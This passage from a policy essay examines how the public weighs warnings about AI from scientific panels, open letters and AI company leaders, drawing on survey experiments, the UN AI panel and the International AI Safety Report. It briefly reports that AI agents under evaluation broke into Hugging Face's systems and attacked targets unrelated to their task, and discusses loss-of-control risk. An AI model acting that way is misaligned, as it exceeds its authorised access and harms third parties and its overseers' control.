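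| Honest experts, claim false | 450, of which 45 | 200, of which 20 |
| Biased experts, claim true | 50, of which 50 | 300, of which 300 |
| Biased experts, claim false | 50, of which 50 | 300, of which 300 |
| Total | 1,000, of which 505 | 1,000, of which 780 |

Because the experts did agree, only the cases with agreement count. For Ann, the claim is true in 410 of those 505 cases, so her belief rises from 50% to 81%. For Ben, it is true in 460 of 780, so his belief rises only to 59%. Both also become more suspicious of bias, with Ann now putting the chance at 20% (100 of 505) and Ben at 77% (600 of 780).

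The announcement persuaded both Ann and Ben to some extent, but it left them 22 points apart on a claim they had agreed about, even though neither reasoned badly. The example also suggests that an endorsement could make a panel less persuasive later. If the endorsement made Ann as suspicious as Ben, the same announcement would raise her belief by 9 points instead of 31.

Orchinik and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked 847 Americans what they would believe if 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed. For each additional percentage point of agreement, belief in human-caused climate change rose by about a quarter of a point on average. People also rated the scientists who agreed as more skilled (by 0.15 points) and more biased (by 0.11). Democrats and Republicans started with different beliefs but changed them in broadly similar ways.

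When the figure for scientific agreement rose from 97% to 99%, 54% of participants lowered their belief in human-caused climate change. Someone who expects honest scientists to include a few dissenters might well find 99% suspicious. An AI panel that reports its dissenters' views, as the IPCC's rules require when those views are scientifically valid, may therefore seem more honest, even if it sounds less unanimous.

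The researchers also tried to improve people's opinion of the scientists. A paragraph on the long history of climate science raised people's belief in climate change and their rating of the scientists' skill by about two points out of 100 each. Another paragraph, on how scientific institutions limit bias, barely changed how biased people thought the scientists were. Republicans' doubts about scientists mostly concern honesty, so an AI panel probably can't remove them just by describing its safeguards.

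Consensus messages may also change little outside such experiments. Participants considered five imaginary levels of agreement one after another, which may have prompted them to raise their answers along with the numbers. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* (Czarnek and Kossowska, 2024) reports three studies of views on COVID-19 vaccines in Poland, with 2,362 participants in total. People who thought that medical scientists agreed about the vaccines tended to approve of them. Telling participants about the agreement raised their estimates of it for at least a week, but didn't significantly change their attitudes to the vaccines or their intentions to get vaccinated. Acknowledging that public opinion was divided didn't help either.

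### Party cues and unexpected messengers

*Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) compared party cues and other endorsements with plain information in ten experiments on 85,191 Americans between 2020 and 2022. The experiments measured intentions to get vaccinated and attitudes to masks.

In October 2020, reading that Trump endorsed a vaccine made Republicans more willing to take it and Democrats less willing. By April 2021, the researchers were surveying only unvaccinated people. In this group, endorsements from Biden and Barack Obama made both Democrats and Republicans less willing, which surprised the researchers. Facts about the vaccines and official guidance on masks had small effects or none, but the effects were similar across the parties.

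This seems to favour issuing a warning with no politician attached. Yet in the vaccine experiment by Pink, Chu and colleagues, unvaccinated Republicans responded better to endorsements from Republican politicians than from Democratic ones. The two findings are compatible, because a Republican politician may be the better messenger for a Republican audience and still put Democrats off if the message reaches everyone. Part of the difference in the vaccine experiment could also have come from Democratic politicians' endorsements putting unvaccinated Republicans off.

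People may be more convincing when their message goes against their own side, as when a Republican endorses a finding about climate change. Alabrese and colleagues tested a similar idea in an additional task, where they showed people economists who shared politically charged research and varied whether the economist also signalled a party. Republicans found economists less credible when the research clashed with their views, but the loss was smaller if the economist leaned right. Democrats, however, trusted a right-leaning economist much less even when the research matched their views.

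People care about a scientist's party even when the scientist delivers no message. Sonmez, Makarovs and Allum (2023), in *Public perception of scientists*, asked 1,005 Americans in March 2020 to choose between pairs of invented scientists for a local advisory board. The scientists varied in sex, race, field, employer and, in some cases, party. Party and professional background affected their choices most, which is another reason for a panel not to reserve scientists' seats by party.

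### From climate and vaccines to AI

These experiments covered an election, climate change, other environmental problems, vaccines, masks, and a few topics such as marijuana and economics, but not AI. The nearest evidence on AI is the survey by Walter and colleagues, in which ideology mattered far less for ratings of AI scientists than for ratings of climate scientists. The survey did not test how those ratings change when an AI scientist takes a side.

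Endorsing a candidate would probably hurt AI experts' credibility too, since the harm to Nature came from the candidate rather than the scientific subject. The harm could be even greater for AI experts, because the endorsement hurt Nature most among people who had not expected it, and few people yet associate AI experts with a party.

The findings on policy advocacy are harder to apply to AI. A panel could probably call for human control of AI, which voters in both parties support, as safely as Wilson called for action on climate change. Calling for a slowdown would be riskier because voters are divided on it. AI experts also disagree about the technology's dangers more than climate scientists do about warming, so a panel will seldom have a consensus figure like climate science's 97%. The experiments on consensus are therefore less useful here than those on messengers.

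Congress is largely split by party on AI, so many voters would see a Republican senator who took an AI warning seriously as an unexpected messenger. In the experiments on vaccines and economists, unexpected messengers persuaded one party more easily than both. A Republican and a Democrat might avoid that problem by presenting the same warning together, but these experiments did not test joint endorsements.

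Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by giving several thousand people the same warning about an AI model and varying whether a Republican, a Democrat, both or neither presents it. A second experiment could vary whether the panel behind the warning also supports a bill. It would need a version in which the panel takes no position on policy, which the research on protests lacked.

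## The international scientific panels on AI

Two international panels already issue the kind of warning that such experiments would test. One writes the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a British summit in 2023, and the other is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, whose members took office in February 2026. Neither is supposed to recommend policies, and unlike the IPCC, neither gives governments line-by-line approval. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for research behind modern AI, chairs the Safety Report panel and co-chairs the UN panel. Agreement between the panels therefore counts for less than it would if different people led them.

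### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023, representatives of 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. They backed a report on the science of AI risk, with Bengio as chair. His team published an interim version in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, each shortly before another summit in the series.

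Researchers led by Bengio write the text, and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, provides the secretariat. About 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominate an expert to an advisory panel that comments on drafts. Governments can object through these nominees, but the writers have full discretion over the content. Senior advisers also comment. For the 2025 edition they included Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is sceptical of such predictions.

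The writers record disagreement in the text. In the 2025 edition, they reported broad agreement that the AI models of the time could not escape human control. On whether AI could do so within several years, they wrote that "some consider it implausible, some consider it likely to occur", while others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. That sentence includes the sceptics' view, but it gives legislators little help in planning because it doesn't indicate how many experts hold each view.

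An annual report also dates quickly. Evidence collection for the 2025 edition ended in early December 2024. Later that month OpenAI published test results for a much stronger model, o3, and Bengio had to add a note about it before publication. In October 2025, Bengio (2025) announced the first of a series of shorter "Key Updates" because AI was "evolving too quickly for an annual report to suffice". A second update followed in November. In *Yoshua Bengio: 'The ball is in policymakers' hands'*, a Transformer interview for the launch of the 2026 edition, he said several concerns had been only theoretical until that year.

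The United States took part in the Bletchley summit under President Biden. Under President Trump, it commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to back the final version, according to TIME. It was unclear whether officials disliked the content or were just pulling out of international projects. Nine days after that edition came out, the United States voted against appointing the members of the UN panel.

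### The UN panel's mandate

The idea for the UN panel came from an advisory body that Secretary-General António Guterres had set up, as Minkara (2026) recounts. Governments, including the Biden administration, committed themselves to creating it in September 2024. They agreed on the details in resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which passed without a vote in August 2025. Its main rules are:

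- The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN.
- The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.
- The panel publishes one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, and shorter thematic briefs when it sees a need.
- Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date.
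- The panel may not deal with military uses of AI.

The disclosure rule became stricter during the negotiations. A June 2025 draft (United Nations, 2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, while the final text requires them to. But the resolution doesn't require anyone to publish the disclosures.

Excluding military AI from the panel's work probably made agreement easier, but it limits what the panel can offer Americans. Many of Trump's voters fear falling behind China, and much of that fear is about military power. The panel can describe what might go wrong if companies keep racing, but it can't assess what the United States might lose militarily by slowing down.

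The resolution also didn't specify how the panel should work. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains that governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. By contrast, the IPCC's member governments jointly decide its rules on conflicts of interest and preparing reports.

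### The vote on the members

More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated. Three UN bodies reviewed them, and Guterres recommended a list of 40, which the General Assembly had to accept or reject as a whole. It accepted the list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the UN's 193 members didn't vote. The Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

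The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence, and said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" new technology. She said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. She also complained that the selection had not been transparent.

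The first objection seems overstated if it concerns only the panel, which writes reports and has no power to regulate. But the same resolution created an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss how to manage AI and the panel presents its findings. Someone who opposes international AI regulation could reasonably see the panel as the first step toward it.

The panel's design gives less support to the fear of authoritarian influence. Two of the 40 members are Chinese and one is Russian, and governments have no formal power over the text, unlike at the IPCC. Still, members who live under an authoritarian government may not feel free to contradict it, even if their contract says they serve in a personal capacity. The complaint about transparency would be the easiest to answer, because the UN could disclose how its reviewers narrowed 2,600 candidates to 40.

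Other governments raised narrower concerns, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, because of his reported management role at a state-owned bank. Britain urged the new members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion.

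The United States voted before the panel had met, so it can't have been reacting to the panel's findings. Better error correction or more careful wording would not have changed the vote, just as they would not have prevented the US withdrawal from the IPCC a month earlier. A Democratic administration had agreed to create the panel and a Republican one opposed it, which is a poor start for a body that needs both parties to believe it. The Americans Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer, a retired University of Colorado professor, could still serve over their government's objection because members don't represent their countries.

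### The preliminary report

At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021, as co-chairs. The panel released the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July and plans a first comprehensive report for 2027.

The preliminary report covers benefits such as earlier detection of breast cancer as well as harms such as sexual deepfakes. One of its strongest warnings concerns AI agents, which are systems that can plan and act on their own to reach a goal. The panel wrote that "there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions" and that evidence of such violations is accumulating.

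The panel's claim is easy to defend because a critic would have to produce a guarantee to refute it, and nobody has one. But no technology comes with a scientific guarantee of good behaviour, and the warning doesn't include how often agents violate instructions or how much harm follows. Someone who already worries about AI will probably read it as an alarm, while someone who doesn't may dismiss it. Both could judge the risk better from a rate measured in a named test, with the test conditions stated. The panel also doesn't use calibrated language in its main warnings, so readers can't easily tell which ones have the best evidence.

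Two weeks before the release, India's ambassador to the UN had urged the panel to give benefits equal attention and to avoid "policy prescription" (Parvathaneni (2026), in *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*). The panel mostly kept to its mandate, but it did conclude that AI companies, governments and scientists need a more sustained way to talk to each other, and it called a UN-based platform "one promising option". It also suggested that a Global Fund on AI, which Guterres had proposed, might help poorer countries.

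These are mild suggestions, and many governments would welcome them. But the United States had objected to the UN's role in AI, and this UN panel recommended expanding it. The panel could have listed the UN platform alongside other options and described the drawbacks of each, including the American objection.

Criticism also came from people who want more control over AI companies. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* objects that the panel defined AI as a system that learns from "experience" and left out the people who build it. It argues that this neutral-sounding definition encourages readers to worry about what machines might do and overlook what companies decide. Elsewhere in its report, the panel wrote that private firms make many of the important decisions about training and release, so the criticism applies more to the definition than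 to the report as a whole.

### Comparison with the IPCC

Both AI panels gave up some of the IPCC's procedure in exchange for speed.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Five to seven years for a full assessment | A full edition about once a year, with shorter updates | Four months for the preliminary report, then one report a year and briefs |
| Governments' role | Approve the summary line by line | Nominate experts who comment on drafts | Appoint the members and hear from the co-chairs up to twice a year |
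| Outside review | Experts comment on two drafts, and the IPCC publishes comments and replies | Advisers, companies and civil society groups comment on drafts | Wider consultation to follow the preliminary report |
| Dissent | Authors report valid minority views, and governments can have objections recorded | Writers describe competing views in the text | Members agree broadly but need not endorse every point |

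The UN panel's speed was most useful after AI agents being evaluated at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. The panel released a brief on the incident on 21 September, whereas an IPCC special report would have taken years. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel separated what the incident showed from what might happen later. It did not predict a severe loss of control, nor did it treat uncertainty about one as evidence that AI would stay controllable. That is a careful way to report an unlikely or poorly understood danger, and it is clearer than the IPCC's "medium confidence" that an Atlantic current won't collapse. But the press release for the brief also declared that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", and journalists are more likely to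 quote that.

Speed also has drawbacks. The preliminary report lists one OECD publication three times in its references, and its disclaimer describes members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning unanimous. Neither slip affects a finding. But the IPCC's glacier error got through a far more thorough review than this one, and a similar mistake about AI would be easy for the panel's opponents to attack.

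Without government approval, no country can delete a sentence or hold up publication, as countries have done at the IPCC. But it also means that countries haven't committed themselves to the findings, so an American official can dismiss the UN report without contradicting anything the United States has signed. Approval, however, would have committed only the administration in office.

The panel's treatment of dissent is its weakest point in the comparison. Its mandate includes documenting disagreements among scientists, and the report does list questions on which the evidence is unclear, such as the effect of AI on jobs. But a reader can't tell which of the 40 members disagreed with what. If two of them had thought the warnings about losing control were exaggerated, the report could still have claimed "broad consensus" without mentioning their view. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel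 on AI’s Preliminary Report* similarly criticizes the panel for not explaining how it decides what to include when members disagree. A short signed note from each dissenter would be enough to show who disagreed and about what.

### Evidence from companies

Much of the evidence on frontier AI belongs to the companies that build it, whereas climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission. The UN panel found that developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share.

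Its report has the same problem. flyingpenguin's blog post *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI* objects to the report's box on dangerous cyber capabilities. The panel's sources for its claims about Anthropic's Mythos model were two pages by Anthropic and a blog post by Mozilla, which was taking part in Anthropic's programme for testing the model. The post calls this a closed circle of interested parties. That may be unfair, since few outsiders had access to the model and better sources may not have existed. But the panel could have told readers in the box that the evidence came from the developer and its partner.

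The International AI Safety Report also relies on companies. The 2026 edition noted that several developers had released models with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It is hard to know how much weight to give such a statement. Admitting a danger is more believable because it can bring regulation and cost a company money, but it can also advertise the product's power. Bengio acknowledged in a speech to the UN Security Council that many people suspect a "marketing stunt", and replied that independent experts had validated the behaviour he was describing.

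Some members of the UN panel work for AI developers, including Google DeepMind and Microsoft (Dawn, *UN unveils independent panel on AI*, 2026). They bring knowledge that academics lack, and the IPCC's rules could allow for them too. But their role becomes a problem when the panel's report discusses their employers' products. Its first example of a scientific benefit is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system. It also lists GigaChat, alongside models from several other countries. GigaChat was made by Sberbank, the Russian state-owned bank where Neznamov has been a managing director. Both mentions may be deserved, but readers can't check whether the members concerned helped write those passages.

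The UN's general rules for such experts don't help much. The United Nations' *Regulations Governing the Status, Basic Rights and Duties of Officials* (2002) require an expert with a conflict of interest to give up the interest or withdraw from the matter. But the Secretary-General decides whether to ask for a financial disclosure statement, and any statement stays confidential. The newer panel thus repeats a weakness of the IPCC, whose disclosure forms are also confidential.

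The panel named its donors but not the amounts they gave. The donors were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the philanthropic Omidyar Network Fund. On 25 September, four days after the panel's brief on OpenAI, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. If the panel had published the amounts and its members' interests in advance, a journalist would have had less to expose.

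### Leaders who speak for themselves

Guterres presented the preliminary report at a press conference with the co-chairs. He told governments "Do not wait" and then left the room, "in full respect for the Panel's independence", according to the United Nations transcript, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026).

With this advice, Guterres answered a question that the panel had left open. The panel had described an "evidence dilemma": governments can act now on limited evidence, or wait for better evidence and perhaps act too late. Choosing between those risks is a political decision, and a Secretary-General is entitled to recommend a choice. But Guterres had also picked the list of members, and his under-secretary-general for technology coordinates the panel's secretariat. Leaving the room was courteous, but a viewer could easily have taken "Do not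 wait" for the panel's own conclusion. A UN News article about the report described the panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory" under a headline about why the world needs to act now (Dickinson, in *AI explained*).

The co-chairs also went beyond the report. In a United Nations (2026) press release on the day of the launch, Ressa said the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" were too high. Whether a risk is too high is a value judgment, and Ressa made that judgment as co-chair about the report's subject.

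Bengio went much further in the autumn. On 23 September, two days after the brief on the OpenAI incident, he published his speech to the Security Council, which called for governments to license frontier AI and require developers to carry liability insurance (Bengio, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). The text doesn't mention the panel, so it is unclear whether he was speaking as its co-chair. On 8 October, in an open letter to AI researchers, he urged those who put safety first to quit and wrote that he didn't expect enough government regulation in time (Bengio, 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*). Five days later he was among the scientists calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

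The letter also promoted LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. He told readers that LawZero and groups like it lacked time "and people like you". The governments of Canada and Germany had given LawZero CAN$300 million, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Germany is also one of the panel's donors.

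If a panel finds that the leading companies can't control their AI, an organization offering safer AI, such as LawZero, will have an easier time recruiting staff and raising money. In the IPCC's terms, Bengio's role at LawZero is therefore closer to a conflict of interest than his belief that AI is dangerous, which is only a bias. He doesn't stand to profit as a shareholder would, though, and LawZero's goal may be admirable. His position there is also public, since the UN lists it beside his name.

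People who think this conduct endangers the panel can point out that readers judge a report partly by who signed it, and Bengio is the panel's best-known member. The United States had accused the UN of wanting to stifle a technology that American companies lead. Three months after the preliminary report, the panel's co-chair asked those companies' researchers to leave. An American official who wants to dismiss the next report can quote the letter without reading the report. Zhang's experiment on Nature suggests that taking sides does the most damage when people had expected neutrality, and the UN has promoted this panel as independent and impartial since announcing it.

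The opposing argument starts from the phrase "personal capacity". The panel appointed experts knowing that they had opinions, and Bengio had warned publicly about catastrophic risks since 2023, so his views couldn't have surprised anyone who followed the subject. The other 39 members didn't sign the letter, and anyone can compare the report with his speeches and see that the panel didn't call for licences or resignations. His concerns also aren't confined to one camp, since by his account the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic gave very similar speeches to the Security Council. A rule of silence might drive away the scientists whose reputations make the panel worth listening to, or prevent them from warning the public about a danger they think is close.

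The protest experiment by Dablander and colleagues gives this side some support, but it measured trust in a large, mostly anonymous group, while the UN panel has two co-chairs who represent it in the media. Most Americans also don't follow AI science, so the letter could be the first thing they hear about Bengio.

UN rules protect an expert's personal convictions but forbid "any kind of public pronouncement that may adversely reflect on their status" or on their independence and impartiality. An official commentary leaves the UN to decide which statements do so, so the rules alone don't settle whether Bengio's letter was a violation. The people who would decide work under a Secretary-General who gave advice similar to the letter's.

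The argument that personal speech is separate from the panel's work seems sound for ordinary members but weak for co-chairs. A co-chair runs the meetings, presents the findings and answers questions about them, so the public has no practical way to tell whether that person is speaking personally or for the panel. Bengio could have written the same letter as one of 40 members with little harm to the panel, or stayed co-chair and left the decision to policymakers, as he did in his February interview. No survey has measured how either choice affects trust in the panel, or whether Republicans and Democrats react differently.

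In the session that begins in September 2027, the General Assembly can decide whether to continue the panel's mandate. The panel has no guaranteed budget and depends partly on voluntary donations, so governments that have lost confidence in it could let it lapse without disputing any of its findings.

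## Open letters and company warnings about AI

Anyone can publish an open letter, and its power to persuade comes mostly from who signs it. Scientists, celebrities and AI company staff have issued four prominent open letters warning about AI since 2023. In the autumn of 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies began to call for a slowdown too.

### Four statements

| Statement | What it asks for | Who signed | What followed |
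|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Labs should stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months | Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio, Steve Wozniak and eventually more than 30,000 others | No leading lab paused |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | The world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority | Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Wide attention, but no agreed policy |
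| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Nobel laureates and almost 65,000 others | No ban |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | The US government should support work on tools for slowing AI development | More than 1,100 AI company employees on the first day | OpenAI endorsed it as a company |

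The pause letter, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute organized, immediately divided AI researchers. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors, who had studied the harms of language models, objected that it focused on hypothetical dangers while companies were already exploiting workers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought it lacked technical detail. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter, and a six-month pause would have helped a latecomer catch up.

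Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had a different objection. He later wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 were too weak to deceive or act on their own coherently, so studying them would have revealed little about the dangers of stronger ones.

Two months after the pause letter, Amodei and Altman both signed the extinction statement. The statement, from the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, was a single 22-word sentence that ranked the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no policy, so someone who wanted to ban advanced AI could sign it, and so could someone who wanted to build it before a less careful rival did. It therefore attracted many people who disagreed about policy, but it gave legislators no proposal to vote on.

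The October 2025 statement seems at first to break this pattern, because it drew an unusually wide coalition despite making a drastic request, a ban on superintelligence. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists the conservative commentators Bannon and Glenn Beck alongside Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral. The Future of Life Institute, which also organized this statement, counted seven former members of Congress, from both parties, among the signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, though the center is not a neutral judge.

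The heads of the leading labs had signed the extinction statement, but they did not sign the call for a ban on superintelligence. The call didn't specify who would decide when scientists broadly agreed, or how anyone would enforce a ban in China. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, raised questions about the call, and other critics complained that the signatories wanted a ban without knowing how to carry one out safely. *AI 140 trying to hold the line*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, replied that companies were building superintelligence without knowing how to do that safely either.

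The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the number of signatories on the first day. The number passed 1,200 the next day and had reached 1,324 by 2 August, when the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote about the letter. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, reported that the signatories included Amodei and chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

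In their open letter, frontier lab employees asked the government to help develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the request as preparation in case a slowdown ever became necessary. People who disagreed about when to use such tools could still agree to build them. In its endorsement, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

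Another letter that summer defended open-weights models, which anyone can download and modify, and it showed how quickly the industry divides over a narrower question. Willison noticed that Anthropic's name was missing. Three days later, the company published its own position, which denied ever wanting to ban such models but called for a crackdown on rivals that train their models on the outputs of American ones.

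The four letters aren't a controlled test, because the events around them differed and a letter open only to company employees will never collect as many names as one open to the public. Amodei's record is more useful because the signatory is the same each time. He supported a sentence about extinction and a request for tools, but he rejected the 2023 pause and in November 2026 still called a general pause "infeasible and undesirable". He puts his name to statements of risk but not to demands to stop, even though he has become more worried.

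### The companies ask for limits

On 12 September 2026 Amodei went further than the July letter and called for an immediate slowdown. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that the agents in the OpenAI incident had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that in six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

His plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic committed to doing at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace.

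On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and impose a "speed limit" on using AI to improve AI. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and would let the government block training or release.

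The other labs spoke out within hours, but they asked for different things. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted shared limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence, with labs proving their safeguards before each new threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported a British proposal for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. The companies had readily agreed in September that AI should slow down, but by the end of November they had three different proposals for how to do it, and Congress had passed none of them.

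### Why motive matters to a reader

Readers who can't test an AI model themselves can still ask what the person warning them stands to gain. A warning that goes against that person's interests is better evidence than one that serves them, because the person would be less likely to issue it if the danger weren't real.

As an invented example, suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is real. If warning the public would reduce a company's sales, the company might warn in 30% of the cases where the danger is real and in 3% of those where it isn't. Out of 1,000 cases, the company would issue 60 true warnings and 24 false ones, so a reader who hears a warning should raise their estimate to about 71%. If warnings are good for business, the company might issue them in 60% of the real cases and 40% of the others. It would then issue 120 true warnings and 320 false ones, and the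 reader should raise their estimate to only about 27%.

People who disagree about company warnings mostly disagree about which of these cases applies. Those who believe Amodei can point out that few businesses ask for the government to have the power to block their products. In January he had named AI companies as a source of danger and admitted that this was "somewhat awkward" for the head of one, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic has also accepted some delays to its own work. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that it postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve the next one.

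Critics reply that these costs are small and the benefits could be large. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argued in September that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown benefits whoever is ahead when it begins. Karpf was willing to accept that Amodei's concern was genuine, but still didn't want the industry to police itself. The voluntary 14-day wait is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone.

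Anthropic's shares were trading by November, and Parekh, citing Reuters, notes that they rose about 8% on the day of the second essay. Investors evidently didn't think the plan would ruin the company, which makes it harder to present the plan as a sacrifice. But the rise is weak evidence about Amodei's motives, since share prices move for many reasons and investors might have liked the prospect of fewer disasters.

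Critics' motives deserve the same scrutiny. The best-known critic of Amodei's plan, David Sacks, is a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council. Venture capitalists make money from startups, which he says the plan would hurt.

### The charge of regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* happens when an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it and uses them for its own benefit, often by shutting out competitors. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing it through "fear-mongering". VandeHei and Allen quote his reply to the November plan, in which he wrote that audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", while companies that make many small custom models can't.

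The arithmetic behind this is sound. A compliance cost of $10 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and half of revenue for one that earns $20 million. The harm therefore depends on which companies the law covers. When a draft bill by Anthropic circulated in Congress in October, Sacks wrote that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He objected that it would cover any model that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. As computing gets cheaper, ordinary startups will reach that number.

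Congress could compromise on this part of the dispute by raising the threshold over time or exempting companies with little revenue. Safety advocates answer that small models can be dangerous too, particularly those that users can download and strip of their safeguards. That may be true, but it supports covering the companies Sacks wants to protect, which makes his suspicion look more reasonable.

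Sacks also argues that a company worried about its own product can slow down without anyone's permission. Conservative outlets such as Townhall repeated this argument. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks wanted companies to face product liability, meaning that people they harm could sue them, instead of an approval system. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said the fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

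The companies' answer is that they face a prisoner's dilemma, the term Axios uses in its headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In such a dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. A lab that slows down alone loses customers to one that doesn't, and the world may be no safer. Liability helps less with the worst outcomes, because no company could pay for a catastrophe and a court can act only afterwards.

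But slowing down together creates a legal problem. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a conservative column published the day of the lawsuit, told the companies to stop pretending that they needed antitrust law suspended so they could "form a cartel".

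The lawsuit puts the companies in an awkward position. A company that slows down alone makes its warning believable because it gives something up, but it may achieve little. The companies might achieve more by slowing down together, but they will look like a cartel. A law would remove the legal problem, but they would have to lobby for it, which invites the accusation that they are shaping regulation for their own benefit.

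That charge doesn't come only from Trump's allies. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, published in the left-leaning New Republic, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for thinking no regulation was needed but didn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. The two parties therefore share a distrust of the companies, but not of scientists. Both would probably also distrust an expert body that repeated the companies' warnings without testing them.

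### Funders, effective altruism and party ties

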